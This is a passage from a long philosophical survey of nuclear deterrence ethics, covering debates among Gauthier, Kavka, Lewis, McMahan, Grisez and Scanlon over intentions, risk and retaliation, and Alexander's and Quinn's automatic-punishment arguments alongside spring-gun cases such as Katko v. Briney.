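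Gauthier allows an exception for threats that belong to a profitable policy. A firm might gain by always retaliating when a competitor cuts its prices. Suppose the policy has saved it 10 million dollars in each of nine disputes, and carrying out the threat in the tenth would cost it 30 million. The firm would still be 60 million dollars ahead, so Gauthier would call it rational to retaliate, even if the firm would do better by not retaliating this time. But he calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. No earlier gains could make up for that, so a rational person would not carry out such a threat, and therefore can't sincerely make one. He admits that this can leave a rational person worse off, because a sincere apocalyptic threat might have saved them.

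Michael Bratman, who disagreed with Gauthier about the toxin, proposed another test in a 1998 essay on the stability of intentions. He asked whether a person who followed through would be glad or sorry at the end. Someone who keeps to a plan to have one glass of wine will be glad the next morning that he refused a second. Someone who drinks the toxin will wish he had poured it away, so on Bratman's test he should not drink it, and if he knows this he can't win the prize. The two tests give different answers about the toxin, but nuclear retaliation fails both if it would only add to the dead. This seriously weakens the view that a leader should carry out a failed nuclear threat, especially as its best-known defender had given it up.

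MacIntosh nevertheless thinks retaliation can be rational. He argues that Gauthier and the critics wrongly assumed that the leader's preferences must stay the same. A leader who wants as little harm as possible would serve that aim best by coming to prefer retaliation. If he can make that change, he can sincerely intend to retaliate, and after an attack he would then most want to do so. This avoids Vorobej's objection, because the leader would no longer see any reason to give up the policy. But he would have become the kind of person Kavka described in the paradox about self-corruption, and his being rational would not make him less dangerous or help the people his missiles target.

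### Lewis on judging two acts and one person

David Lewis agreed with Kavka in *Devil's bargains and the real world*. He wrote that if the intention to retaliate is truly necessary, it can be right to form it and wrong to fulfill it. Gauthier had called this inconsistent because anyone who accepts a policy must accept the actions it requires. Lewis replied that he was judging two different acts: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He added that, sadly, the right act might cause the wrong one.

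Lewis thought this answer was too quick, because the same person performs both acts. He asked his readers to suppose that American deterrence really was paradoxical, and to consider the crews in the missile fields and submarines. He called such a crewman "benefactor and fiend in one." By forming the intention to retaliate, the crews have protected their country in the best way possible, but they are also ready to massacre people on an unprecedented scale only for revenge.

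Lewis didn't condemn every desire for revenge. He thought people could hardly love their country without being disposed to harm its enemies, and he could not bring himself to reproach an Afghan patriot who wanted to avenge his countrymen. But nuclear revenge would fall mostly on people who had not chosen the war. Lewis regarded most Soviet citizens as victims of their government, slaves who obeyed it out of fear.

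Lewis refused to say whether such a man is good or bad overall. The man does right and would do wrong, and Lewis saw no need to say more unless someone had to send the man to heaven or hell. He compared the case to one that the philosopher Philippa Foot had put to him, of a Nazi who conscientiously kills Jews because he believes it is his duty. We can admire the Nazi's sense of duty and detest his idea of what it requires, without combining the two into an overall judgment.

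This is a sensible way to describe people but less useful for deciding what to do about them. Someone choosing a missile officer has to accept or reject a candidate's character as a whole. If the country needs officers who would carry out a pointless massacre, Lewis's view implies that it should appoint them before an attack and hope that they disobey afterward.

### Three answers compared

Dworkin identifies four possible combinations of views about threatening and using nuclear weapons. He knew of nobody who thought it right to use them but wrong to threaten to. The table shows the other three.

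| Position | Form the intention? | Retaliate if attacked? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny | No | No | Gives up protection that might save millions |
| Gauthier in 1984 | Yes | Yes | Requires a massacre after its purpose has gone |
| Kavka and Lewis | Yes | No | Nobody can form the intention while planning not to act on it |

With the figures used for Gauthier's formula, a state that follows Kenny is ten times as likely to suffer an attack. Kenny replies that preventing a massacre does not entitle anyone to become willing to commit one. He can also question the figures, because they depend on the assumption that only a sincere intention would deter. If that assumption is true, his position has a terrible consequence, and only someone who already holds a very strict rule against willingness to kill the innocent is likely to accept it.

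Gauthier's early position requires a leader to kill millions of people because of a calculation that has already turned out badly. The best defense of it is that a threat protects people only if someone would carry it out. This is a good reason to want such a person in command before an attack, but it gives him no reason to fire afterward. Kroon adds an objection about integrity. He reads Gauthier as finding it odd to call a leader irrational when the leader has not changed and is only carrying out a rational intention. But Kroon finds it at least as odd for someone who rejects vicious and useless acts everywhere else to intend one here.

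Dworkin opposes nuclear threats but agrees with Gauthier that carrying out a legitimate threat would need no separate justification. Gauthier was confident that the threat was rational and inferred that retaliation was too. Someone more confident that retaliation would be wrong can reason from that to rejecting the threat.

Kavka and Lewis accept the protection that the intention gives without approving of the massacre. But a leader can't adopt their position as a plan. If he plans to form the intention and then not fulfill it, he is bluffing, and they are discussing a case in which bluffing fails. Lewis acknowledged that to implant an intention in yourself, you would have to implant something that would move you to act on it. So a leader who followed his advice to form the intention would probably ignore his advice not to fulfill it. Lewis can reply that he was judging the two acts, not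 offering a plan, and that both judgments may be correct even if no one can be trusted to live by them. Kroon is more optimistic, and argues that a fully rational leader can form the intention while knowing that acting on it would be irrational.

### Lewis's doubts about real deterrence

Lewis compared the paradox to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven other souls in return for yours. If you accept, you seem to be both a hero and a damned soul who hates God. Lewis thought a Christian should reply that the case is bogus, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell souls. He thought the paradox was equally bogus as an account of American nuclear policy.

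The paradox does not arise if a state can deter without intending to retaliate. Lewis mentions several ways it might do so, including pretending, leaving the enemy uncertain and making retaliation automatic. But his main argument was that nobody could ever know that retaliation would be useless. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many nuclear explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how many of his people would survive, which way the wind was carrying the fallout, or how many missiles the enemy still had. Surrender might be best. A counterattack might be futile, or it might be the only way to save the country. Lewis concluded that the president could be right to order one, and that crews who knew even less could be right to obey.

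If so, leaders can intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, retaliation would be right. Lewis thought this would provide "deterrence galore," because even the most careful strike on the enemy's remaining missiles would destroy much else, and the enemy couldn't be sure that an angry president would be careful. He recalled that the much smaller American arsenal of the late 1940s had seemed enough to deter Stalin.

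Kavka and Kenny objected that a limited threat still needs a threat of all-out revenge behind it, to keep a war from escalating. Lewis replied that a country under all-out attack could not tell that the attack was all-out, so it would never knowingly face a choice between pointless revenge and doing nothing. He knew that the American war plan contained "massive attack options," but he thought planners always produced more options than anyone meant to use.

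A leader is in Kavka's special deterrent situation only if he knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and Lewis is right that few real presidents could know that. But a president's ignorance would not make a counterattack any less indiscriminate. Lewis accepted that it would massacre vast numbers of the enemy's own victims, and defended it because he thought consequentialism, though "all wrong as everyday ethics," becomes right when the stakes are high enough. Kenny and the bishops would reply that nobody may massacre civilians on the chance that it will do some good.

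Kroon thinks, contrary to Lewis, that real governments did intend massive retaliation, if only as a last resort. Lewis admitted he might be wrong about this. If anyone in the chain of command intended more than could possibly be right, he wrote, that person was wicked and a danger to mankind, and should lose his post at once. Lewis still saw no paradox, because he thought a lesser threat would deter just as well. He thought forming such an intention would be wrong because of the needless danger it created, not because carrying it out would be wrong.

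## Whether intention or risk makes deterrence wrong: the debate from 1985

In 1985 McMahan, like Lewis, worried more about the danger of a massacre than about the intention to commit one, but he opposed deterrence, while Lewis accepted it. McMahan knew that some opponents of deterrence, especially theologians, relied only on the standard argument about wrongful intentions. He thought that argument was mistaken and wanted to give them a better one.

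### A ban with exceptions or without

McMahan's main target is the second step of the argument, the wrongful intentions principle. He asks whether the rule has exceptions.

If deterrence keeps the peace, the intention to retaliate is an evil that good results might outweigh. Sir Arthur Hockaday, a defender of deterrence, called it "a morally acceptable price" for peace and freedom. An opponent can reply that deterrence doesn't keep the peace, but that argument is about consequences and hardly needs the point about intentions.

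If the rule has no exceptions, deterrence is forbidden whatever the results. McMahan thinks a government that successfully deters its enemies would then be acting as wrongly as one that burns their cities. In his view, the stronger a duty is, the more wrong it is to break it and the more it takes to excuse breaking it. The duty not to murder is stronger than the duty not to lie, so anything that excused a murder would also excuse a lie, but not the reverse. Nothing excuses breaking an absolute duty, so all absolute duties are equally strong, and it is equally wrong to break any of them.

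An absolutist might answer that two equally wrong acts need not be equally bad. Murdering a hundred people is worse than murdering one, even if both are absolutely forbidden. McMahan accepts this, but says such comparisons concern an act's results or what it reveals about the person. Successful deterrence and nuclear war would still be on a par if judged by their intrinsic character alone, which he finds absurd.

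McMahan's weakest step is to infer that forbidden acts are all equally wrong because the prohibitions against them have no exceptions. The American Catholic moralist Germain Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, points out that the Catholic tradition allows one to advise a person determined to do wrong to choose the lesser evil, though that person may not rightly choose either. This advice makes sense only if some forbidden acts are graver than others. McMahan had better evidence in the conduct of absolutists such as the American bishops, who did not demand that the government renounce its deterrent at once.

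### Sinceria and Incertia

McMahan next imagines two countries threatened by the same nuclear power. Each is likely to be attacked without a deterrent, and much less likely with one. Neither is a democracy, and each needs so few weapons that only a handful of people control them. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have heard the standard argument and deliberately avoided deciding whether to retaliate. They believe retaliation would be wrong, but under the pressure of an attack they might fire anyway.

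Incertia's leaders cannot entirely hide their hesitation, so the enemy is less afraid of them. Suppose that Sinceria has a 1 percent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 4 percent chance and would retaliate half the time. Sinceria's chance of firing is 1 percent, and Incertia's is

0.04 × 0.5 = 2 percent.

With these invented figures, Incertia is twice as likely as Sinceria to commit a massacre and four times as likely to suffer one, yet under the standard argument, only Sinceria is in the wrong.

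The example shows that a policy can be very dangerous even if nobody has the forbidden intention. It doesn't show that the intention is innocent, because someone could say that Sinceria's intention and the risk Incertia takes are both wrong. The example also depends on how much the hesitation of Incertia's leaders encourages the enemy. If Incertia's chance of being attacked were below 2 percent, that hesitation would make a massacre less likely.

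McMahan's other example involves no risk of a massacre. He imagines being elected head of a nuclear state. The state will very probably be attacked if it gives up its deterrent and almost certainly won't be if it keeps it. He finds nuclear weapons so abhorrent that he is sure he would never use them, and nobody can fire them without him. He therefore bluffs and tells no one. His officers believe the threat and are ready to fire on his order.

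McMahan thinks bluffing would be a duty, since it would probably save millions of lives without any risk that the bluffer would take them. But according to the standard argument, the policy is wrong because it needs officers who have the forbidden intention.

### Who answers for the officers

McMahan also doubts, because of those officers, that any real deterrent is only a bluff. The armed forces could not tell them to avoid thinking about what they would do, and no politician could run for office on a promise to bluff. Voters who support a deterrent therefore authorize other people to form the intention to use it, whatever the president privately thinks.

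This makes the president or the voters guilty only if they are responsible for what the officers intend. A bluffing president could say that his officers are free adults, responsible for their own intentions. McMahan replies that voters could say the same about the president and, with a clear conscience, demand a deterrent. To rule this out, the standard argument needs a further principle, that it is wrong to cause someone else to do or intend wrong. But the argument then condemns the harmless bluffer.

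McMahan later gave a reason to doubt a strict version of the principle. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), he describes a commander in a just war who needs to destroy a military site next to a children's hospital. The site is important enough to justify the children's deaths as a side effect. One available pilot would aim at the site but probably be shot down or miss. The other is an excellent pilot who would drop the bomb to kill the children and terrorize the enemy. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act wrongly but that the commander may send him, because each of us is responsible mainly for his own intentions.

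This only partly applies to deterrence. The commander uses a bad intention that the pilot already has, and the commander's raid is justified. A nuclear state trains people to be ready to obey an order that, according to the first step of the standard argument, nobody should ever give.

### The argument from risk

McMahan's replacement argument keeps the first step, that using the weapons would be wrong, and changes the other two:

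- Other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that risks wrongdoing in one's name.
- Any deterrent that citizens of a democracy could support carries a risk that someone will use the weapons with their authorization.

Other things being equal, then, citizens should not support a deterrent. McMahan argues that you can risk doing something deliberately, even though you can always decide not to do it. For example, a man with a violent temper who buys a gun risks killing someone.

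This argument counts against both Sinceria and Incertia, and it allows the lone leader to bluff. McMahan notes the paradox that the leader's own citizens could not rightly support him, presumably because they can't know he is bluffing. The argument is still deontological, because it concerns the massacres a country might itself commit, not how to minimize massacres by everyone.

The price of the new argument is the phrase "other things being equal." McMahan admits that the consequences of disarming might be bad enough to justify taking the risk. Suppose we count each death our country causes as *w* times as bad as a death it fails to prevent. Let the chance of an attack be 10 percent without a deterrent and 1 percent with one, and let the attack and the retaliation each kill 50 million people. The weighted deaths, in millions, are

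without a deterrent: 0.10 × 50 = 5;

with a deterrent: 0.01 × (50 + 50*w*) = 0.5 + 0.5*w*.

The deterrent comes out worse only if *w* is greater than 9, meaning that killing is more than nine times as bad as failing to save. If the deterrent only halved the chance of attack, it would come out worse for any *w* above 1. Few deontologists would express their view as a multiplier, but the example shows how much depends on whether deterrence works, a question that supporters of the argument about intentions had been able to ignore.

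McMahan had complained that consequences can outweigh the standard argument if it allows exceptions. They can outweigh his own argument too, but to do so they must outweigh a danger to millions of people, not just someone's willingness to kill them.

### The public threat

McMahan had thought the standard argument looked weak because its supporters were reluctant to accept its conclusion. Two years later, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987) accepted that conclusion. They thought the West should give up its deterrent without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

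An essay in The New York Review of Books called the book the most important contribution so far to the ethics of deterrence. According to the essay, the book's authors, all Catholics, based their case on "common morality," meaning the moral teaching of the Torah as Christians had passed it down, which absolutely forbids killing the innocent on purpose. They argued that Western deterrence rested on threats of "city swapping," in which Moscow was a hostage for New York or London, and of total retaliation in a full-scale war.

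Grisez had set out the reasoning about intention in his 1982 article, with Boyle's help. He compares deterrence to the case of a terrorist with a bomb who is ready to kill himself and others if he doesn't get what he wants. The terrorist hopes that nobody will die, but Grisez considers him a murderer already because he is willing to kill if his demands are refused, even if he never does.

Grisez thought Reagan might have secretly decided never to fire, and said that such a decision would be to his credit but would not change the policy. The United States stated its threat in official documents, and Congress relied on them when it funded the weapons. Grisez concluded that the nation's public act included the will to kill, and that citizens shared in it unless they really dissociated themselves. The 1987 book adds that submarine crews must intend to fire when ordered, even if their leaders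 are bluffing.

Grisez also denied that a government could tolerate its own deterrent as a lesser evil. He said that in traditional moral theology an authority tolerates other people's wrongdoing, and that nobody can merely tolerate what he himself is choosing to do.

The three authors acknowledged that disarmament would be dangerous. They expected the West to end up at best like Finland, making concessions to the Soviet Union, and at worst like Poland or Czechoslovakia. The reviewer thought they exaggerated this danger, since a Soviet Union in serious economic trouble would hardly want to govern the richer countries of the West. The three authors had already argued that the consequences, good or bad, were irrelevant.

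The idea of a public intention is the least convincing part of their case. A government can commit its country to something none of its ministers wants to do, as when it signs a treaty they all hope to break. But a threat is not a promise, as Pruss says in defending bluffs, and a government that failed to carry one out would wrong nobody. McMahan's lone leader makes a public threat as clear as any real one, and it puts no one in danger of retaliation. Anything murderous about his policy must be in the minds of his officers. The point about submarine crews is therefore stronger than the point about official documents.

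### A readiness to do wrong that one will never use

Pruss suggests that it is not always wrong to become ready to do wrong. In his example, you save yourself in a maze by learning to obey an expert without thinking. He considers the objection that obeying an expert is usually harmless, whereas a leader acquires a readiness for one specific act that is always wrong. He answers that even all-out retaliation could be permissible. An attack might have destroyed 99.9 percent of the retaliating country's weapons and left only a few aimed at legitimate military targets, or the enemy's civilians might all be safe in shelters when retaliation was the only way to prevent another strike.

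Pruss also changes the maze so that the expert might tell you to swing your sword at what looks like a small child but is really a killer robot. To escape, you would then need to be willing to do something that seems wrong at the time. He is not completely sure that anyone may trust an expert that far.

His cases of permissible retaliation do little to justify ordinary deterrence, because an enemy would have little to fear from a thousandth of an arsenal or from missiles its people could survive in shelters. More important, he says typical cases of deterrence lack the moral certainty his argument requires.

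Moral certainty is especially hard to keep up over time. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

Even if the chance that deterrence fails is only 0.1 percent a year, it reaches about 5 percent over 50 years. A leader might be morally certain that deterrence will hold through his own term, but a country that plans to rely on it for generations cannot be. Without that certainty, Pruss's question becomes the same as McMahan's, which is how much risk of doing wrong is too much.

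### Judging the act apart from the intention

Many philosophers now doubt that an intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. In his part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon develops an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. Suppose a commander asks his prime minister to approve a raid on a munitions plant that would kill civilians nearby and probably weaken public support for the war. It would be odd for the prime minister to answer that his approval depends on whether the commander intends the civilians to die.

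Scanlon says the raid is permissible if destroying the plant is enough to justify the deaths. Bombing the same people only to demoralize their country is wrong because that purpose does not justify killing them. The pilot's intention shows how well he has reasoned, and perhaps what kind of person he is, but the act is wrong because of the reasons against it. Scanlon allows that intentions matter in some cases. If a friend lets you describe your election strategy while she secretly plans to run against you, she wrongs you, because you would not tell her if you knew. He discussed the question at greater length in *Moral Dimensions* (2008).

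Scanlon's view has a fairly clear implication for nuclear deterrence, though his paper is not about it. A president deciding whether to keep a deterrent would have to ask whom it endangers and whether the protection justifies the danger, not whether his intentions are pure. An intention to retaliate would still matter, because it makes retaliation more likely. Scanlon's view would therefore remove the second step of the standard argument but leave McMahan's argument from risk intact.

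*Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Wisconsin, defends the opposite view. It argues that any theory meant to guide action must include the wrongful intentions principle, and that consequentialism cannot justify looking for a corrupt leader. This is a good objection to telling a leader to intend one thing and do another, but Scanlon's view does not require that advice.

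Surprisingly, McMahan defends double effect against Scanlon. In 2009 he estimated that it had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers, and recalled young authors dismissing it in a footnote when they submitted papers to the journal *Ethics*. His example is a government that surrenders automatically when too few of its citizens support the war. A bomber could end the war by killing enough of the supporters, without terrifying anyone or destroying anything of military value. Most people would call this wrong, but McMahan argues that Scanlon cannot easily explain why, because a military advantage is only a means to winning and here the bomber wins without one.

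McMahan's two positions are compatible, because a bad intention might make it worse to drop a bomb even if a nuclear deterrent is wrong mainly because someone might use it. In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, the philosopher Anton Markoč (2016) agrees with Scanlon that intentions in themselves never make an act permissible or impermissible, but finds the best-known arguments for this view flawed. He relies instead on the failure of attempts to prove the opposite. That failure is not enough to refute a principle as widely held as the one Kavka challenged, but it does make it risky to rest the whole case against deterrence on that principle.

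### Changing the targets

A country would need no wrongful intention if it could deter its enemies by threatening only strikes that would be right to carry out. Lewis tried to design such a deterrent in *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT* (1986), an abridged version of *Finite Counterforce* (1989). The 1986 title refers to two schools of strategy, Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD) and Nuclear Use Theorists (NUTS).

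Lewis's MADman buys a fairly small force that can survive an attack and destroy cities. He has no reason to buy more, and the enemy has no reason to fear a disarming strike. But if deterrence fails, he can only commit a useless massacre. A NUT buys enough weapons to destroy the enemy's forces, which would at least protect his own country. But such a force works best if it is used first, so the enemy has a reason to fire even earlier, and both sides have a reason to keep building. The NUT would also kill huge numbers of people, since some Soviet missile fields were close to Moscow.

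Lewis proposed buying a small force, as the MADman does, and using it only against military targets, as the NUT would. After an attack, the country would strike the enemy's remaining weapons to save whatever lives it could, and would accept a less effective strike to spare enemy civilians. He favored accurate missiles with smaller warheads, but only enough of them to destroy as much of the enemy's forces as the MADman's arsenal could.

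Such a modest plan might not seem frightening. Lewis answered that a cautious enemy would fear any large nuclear force. He compared the enemy to a burglar, who stays away from a house with a tiger in it without working out what the tiger would do, even if someone has told him it is tame. This may well be true, but Lewis wants the enemy to be deterred by the thought that the country might destroy his cities after all. Walzer objected to Ramsey that people are responsible for the threats they rely on even if they never make them, and the same objection applies here. Lewis's plan does answer the charge of murderous intention, provided the officers who would fire the missiles share his restraint.

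Sagan argued in 2023 that better technology had made this kind of restraint more practical. A warhead from an early Polaris submarine missile would have landed more than a mile from its target half the time. American aircraft can now carry far more accurate bombs, whose yield can be set to a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. The Obama administration also declared that American nuclear plans must follow the law of armed conflict.

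Sagan would have the United States threaten an enemy's armed forces and leaders but never its civilians, even in reply to an attack on American civilians. It would use nuclear weapons only against targets that conventional weapons could not destroy, and would choose the smallest one that would work. It would also stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and work in good faith toward disarmament. Sagan thinks dictators may not care much about their own people but probably do care about their armies, their power and their lives. If he is right, a threat can be frightening without depending on civilian deaths, as Ramsey's had to.

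But many military targets are in cities. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that people exaggerate how many civilians a counterforce strike would spare. So some of the largest strikes would still be disproportionate, and a limited strike could lead to one.

Sagan also admits that a leader who expects to be killed, or to lose his missiles, may fire early. He would rather accept that danger than rely on threats against cities, which enemies may no longer believe. Whether this is the better choice depends on how much the danger grows. For example, if a threat against cities carries a 1 percent chance of a war that kills 100 million people, the expected toll is 1 million deaths. If a threat against military targets carries a 3 percent chance of a war that kills 40 million, the expected toll is 1.2 million, even though each strike on them is easier to justify.

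A military target does not make a strike right either. Sagan describes a secret war game in which Obama administration officials had to respond to Russia firing a nuclear missile at a NATO base in the Baltics. One group ordered a conventional strike on Russian forces. Another preferred nuclear strikes on military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack.

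## Automatic punishment in philosophy and the Soviet Perimeter system, 1971 to 1991

Nuclear threats endanger people who have done nothing wrong, like the Belarusians in that war game. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander set this difficulty aside by imagining a machine that could harm only the guilty. He was writing about criminal punishment, but he saw the connection with nuclear deterrence and cited Kavka.

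### The satellite and the crocodiles

Alexander (1980) starts *The Doomsday Machine* with the hanging of pickpockets, which most people he asked thought excessive even if it discouraged theft. He then describes a satellite that detects every crime and can tell what the criminal was thinking. The society that built it counts only clear violations of other people's rights as crimes, and has told everyone what the satellite does. If someone knowingly commits a crime without excuse, the satellite immediately destroys him with a ray. It does this both to murderers and to people who deliberately overpark, and the authorities cannot stop it.

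If hanging pickpockets is excessive, killing someone over a parking space presumably is too. Alexander tries to undermine this judgment with other cases. In one, a burglar telephones to say that he will rob your house tonight and asks you to leave your valuables in plain sight because he has a weak heart. You hide them on the top shelf of a closet and come home to find him dead. In another, a man who cannot swim writes that he will try to cross your moat the first time your castle is empty. Alexander thinks you have no duty to leave out the valuables or drain the moat. He thinks you may also keep an electric fence switched on, or store your jewels on top of a cliff that a thief has sworn to climb. He argues that the satellite is no different, because in every case the wrongdoer knows the danger, has no right to do what he is doing and goes ahead anyway.

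Alexander then looks for a difference between these cases and harsh punishment. A thief has some chance of escaping the gallows, but the people he polled thought it would make no difference if the satellite caught only one criminal in three. They also did not care whether the ray struck at once or a year later, especially after he replaced the crocodiles in his moat with snakes whose venom takes a year to kill. To answer the objection that a moat prevents a theft while the satellite only reacts to one, Alexander describes a diamond that has a bomb inside it and a notice warning thieves. The explosion would destroy the diamond too, so it would not save the owner's property, but he sees no valid objection to it on the thief's behalf.

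He concludes that punishment combines two practices. Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve and no more. Prevention creates dangers that discourage people from doing wrong, and these may be far worse than a wrongdoer deserves if they meet two conditions:

- the person in danger has no right to do the act that triggers the harm;
- he has had adequate notice of it.

Someone who goes ahead under these conditions has taken a bad but fair gamble, and Alexander thinks respecting people's autonomy includes letting them lose such gambles.

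Alexander extends this reasoning to a case in which five hundred sunbathers are trespassing on a courthouse lawn and removing them would be expensive. He says the sheriff may put an automatic machine gun on the roof, warn the sunbathers that it will start firing in five minutes, and leave. Many readers will take this as a good reason to reject the argument. A cliff that nobody could climb would protect the jewels even if nobody ever fell from it, whereas the machine gun protects the lawn only because it kills people. In *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, Cogley (2017) draws a related distinction between moving property to a place that is already dangerous and creating a new danger around it.

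The last difference Alexander considers is human control. He imagines the owner of a castle coming home to find his crocodiles attacking a trespasser who had fair warning. The owner could call them off with a whistle. Alexander asks whether the owner must do so, but does not answer. If he must, perhaps a judge who could still spare a thief must also do so. In that case, Alexander says, we may have "a great incentive for building a Doomsday Machine," because it would pose the same harsh threat and nobody could be obliged to stop it.

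Alexander mentions two reasons why a harsh punishment might be wrong if we can still withhold it after the wrongdoing. The first is that the harm would be our own doing and not just the result of the wrongdoer's gamble. The second is that wrongdoers might underestimate the risk because they expect us to relent, which would make the gamble unfair. He leaves both objections open but says that, if sound, they are a reason to hand punishment over to "monsters or Doomsday Machines." In a note, he compares this with Kavka's argument about nuclear deterrence.

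It seems to me that the whistle example counts against the machine. If the owner must call off the crocodiles to save the trespasser, it is because a man's life matters more than keeping him out of the castle. His life would matter just as much if the owner had thrown the whistle away that morning. He could reply that throwing it away may save lives, because fewer people will enter a moat if nobody can call the crocodiles off. That may be true, but an argument about how well the threat works does not show that giving up control makes the killing innocent.

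### From the right to threaten to the right to punish

The American philosopher Warren Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, used similar imaginary devices to defend ordinary punishment. People usually reason from the punishment to the threat. If it would be wrong to do something to a criminal, they conclude that it is wrong to threaten it, as Kenny and the American bishops did about retaliation. Quinn reasoned in the opposite direction:

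1. People may protect themselves with devices that would automatically harm anyone who wronged them.
2. Setting up a system of punishment is morally equivalent to setting up such devices.
3. People may therefore threaten to punish wrongdoers.
4. If the threat did not violate a wrongdoer's rights, carrying it out does not violate them either.

Daniel Farrell, who doubted that intentions are fully voluntary, explains the appeal of the first step in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990). Suppose a device always injures anyone who attacks you, and it reduces the chance of an attack from 20 percent to 2 percent. Attacking you is now more dangerous, but people who leave you alone face no risk. Farrell thinks it is fair to put the risk on people who can avoid it by not doing wrong, provided they know about the device and the harm stays within limits.

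Farrell rejects the fourth step. He argues that installing a device is one act, but making a threat and carrying it out are two, and each needs its own justification. Suppose you share a desert island with one other person, who will probably try to kill you unless you threaten to kill him. The other person ignores your threat, his attack fails, and he then has a complete change of heart, so that you know he will never attack anyone again. Farrell thinks you cannot justify killing him now without appealing to retribution, although you could have justified installing a device that would have killed him in the same situation.

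In Farrell's view, you may carry out a threat when failing to do so would invite further attacks. Nation N no longer has that reason once it has been destroyed. A machine could therefore make a moral difference for N's leaders, because they would never have to carry out the retaliation they could not justify. They would still have to justify installing the machine and everything it might do.

Cogley objects that Quinn's devices are not much like punishment. A judge who sends someone to prison intends to harm him. Once a device is running, nobody chooses to harm anyone, so the people who installed it foresee the harm but do not intend it, as Quinn admitted. If this objection is sound, it weakens Quinn's case for punishment but strengthens the defense of machine-held threats. Walzer denied that the builders of an automatic deterrent could excuse themselves in this way.

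Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, criticizes a different part of the argument. Quinn thought it wrong to punish an attacker solely to deter other people, because that would use him as a means. He hoped to avoid this by basing punishment on the right of self-protection. Otsuka argues that this right allows a victim to punish an attacker in order to deter others, and that officials may do so on behalf of the people they protect. If Otsuka is right, Quinn's theory permits the kind of punishment it was meant to rule out.

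In *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* (2008), the law professors Finkelstein and Katz show how easily such arguments can move, by steps that each look reasonable, to permitting what they began by forbidding. They begin by assuming that a homeowner may not shoot a thief to save a television set. But it seems that he may threaten to shoot. If so, perhaps he may install a gun that fires automatically, to make the threat believable. And if the automatic gun may fire, it is hard to see why he may not pull the trigger himself.

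Farrell stops at the last step, saying that the homeowner has to justify a second act. Finkelstein and Katz reply that a person can make himself almost as automatic as a gun by refusing to reconsider his plan. They suggest that an otherwise wrong act may be permissible as part of a justified plan, and that this may even apply to nuclear retaliation. They require the whole plan, including the retaliation, to be proportionate to what it protects. But unlike a gun, someone who refuses to reconsider can still change his mind at any moment. He is responsible for continuing to refuse, so the difference between one act and two matters morally.

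### Spring guns

Courts had long been deciding real cases of this kind, the best known of which is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that people had been breaking into for ten years. In 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at an intruder's stomach, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning. A month later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant looking for old bottles and fruit jars to steal, opened the door, and the shot blew away much of his lower leg. Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and was fined $50. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

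The Brineys lived several miles away, and Edward testified that he had not intended to injure anyone. The jury still found that they had acted with malice, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award. It relied on the rule that an owner may not do with a mechanical device what he has no right to do in person, and quoted an earlier opinion that an injury from a spring gun is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it." One judge dissented because he thought the jury should have decided more clearly whether the couple meant to shoot intruders or only to scare them, though he would have held them liable if they had meant to shoot.

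The legal authority the court cited for its rule adds that giving notice does not create a right to use such a device. This contradicts Alexander, who thought notice could justify a harm that would otherwise be out of proportion. English judges were once closer to his view. In 1820 they held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue after stepping on a wire that set one off. The public protested so strongly that seven years later Parliament banned spring guns, except those protecting a house at night. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) also makes it a crime to set a trap that can seriously injure a person who springs it, and makes no exception for posting a warning.

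Under the rule in Katko's case, an owner may use a device if he could lawfully have fired the gun himself. The Supreme Court of California was stricter in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). Don Ceballos had mounted a pistol in his garage, and it shot a sixteen-year-old in the face as he opened the door. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been at home. The court upheld his conviction for assault because it did not want guilt to depend on whether the person who opened the door happened to be a burglar or a child, firefighter or police officer. It described deadly devices as "without mercy or discretion," whereas an owner who is present may realize that he does not need to shoot.

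These cases count against the idea that people escape blame by being absent when their device fires. They also suggest that a device can be worse than its owner, because it cannot detect that the situation differs from the one he expected. They do not refute Alexander, whose satellite never mistakes a firefighter for a thief, and they concern property, whereas a nuclear deterrent protects lives.

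### Why the argument does not extend to cities

An automatic nuclear deterrent aimed at cities fails both of Alexander's conditions. The inhabitants have not attacked anyone, and warning them would be useless. A thief who hears about the crocodiles can stay out of the moat, but a child in Moscow could not avoid retaliation by behaving well, because her government could risk her life by attacking without giving her any say. If the chance of a Soviet attack was 2 percent and retaliation was certain, the chance that her city would be struck in retaliation was 2 percent whatever she did.

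Cogley discusses a similar problem about punishment from the philosopher David Boonin. Suppose a state could deter more crime by also punishing criminals' children, and this would save five innocent people for every child it harmed. Cogley replies that the right of self-defense allows us to shift harm from innocent people to those who have made the harm unavoidable, but not to harm some innocent people to save others. Farrell likewise limits his principles to threats against wrongdoers, though he thinks it conceivable that a threat against innocent people could be justified in some other way. Defenders of retaliation against cities therefore need a different argument, such as Kavka's premise about preventing catastrophes.

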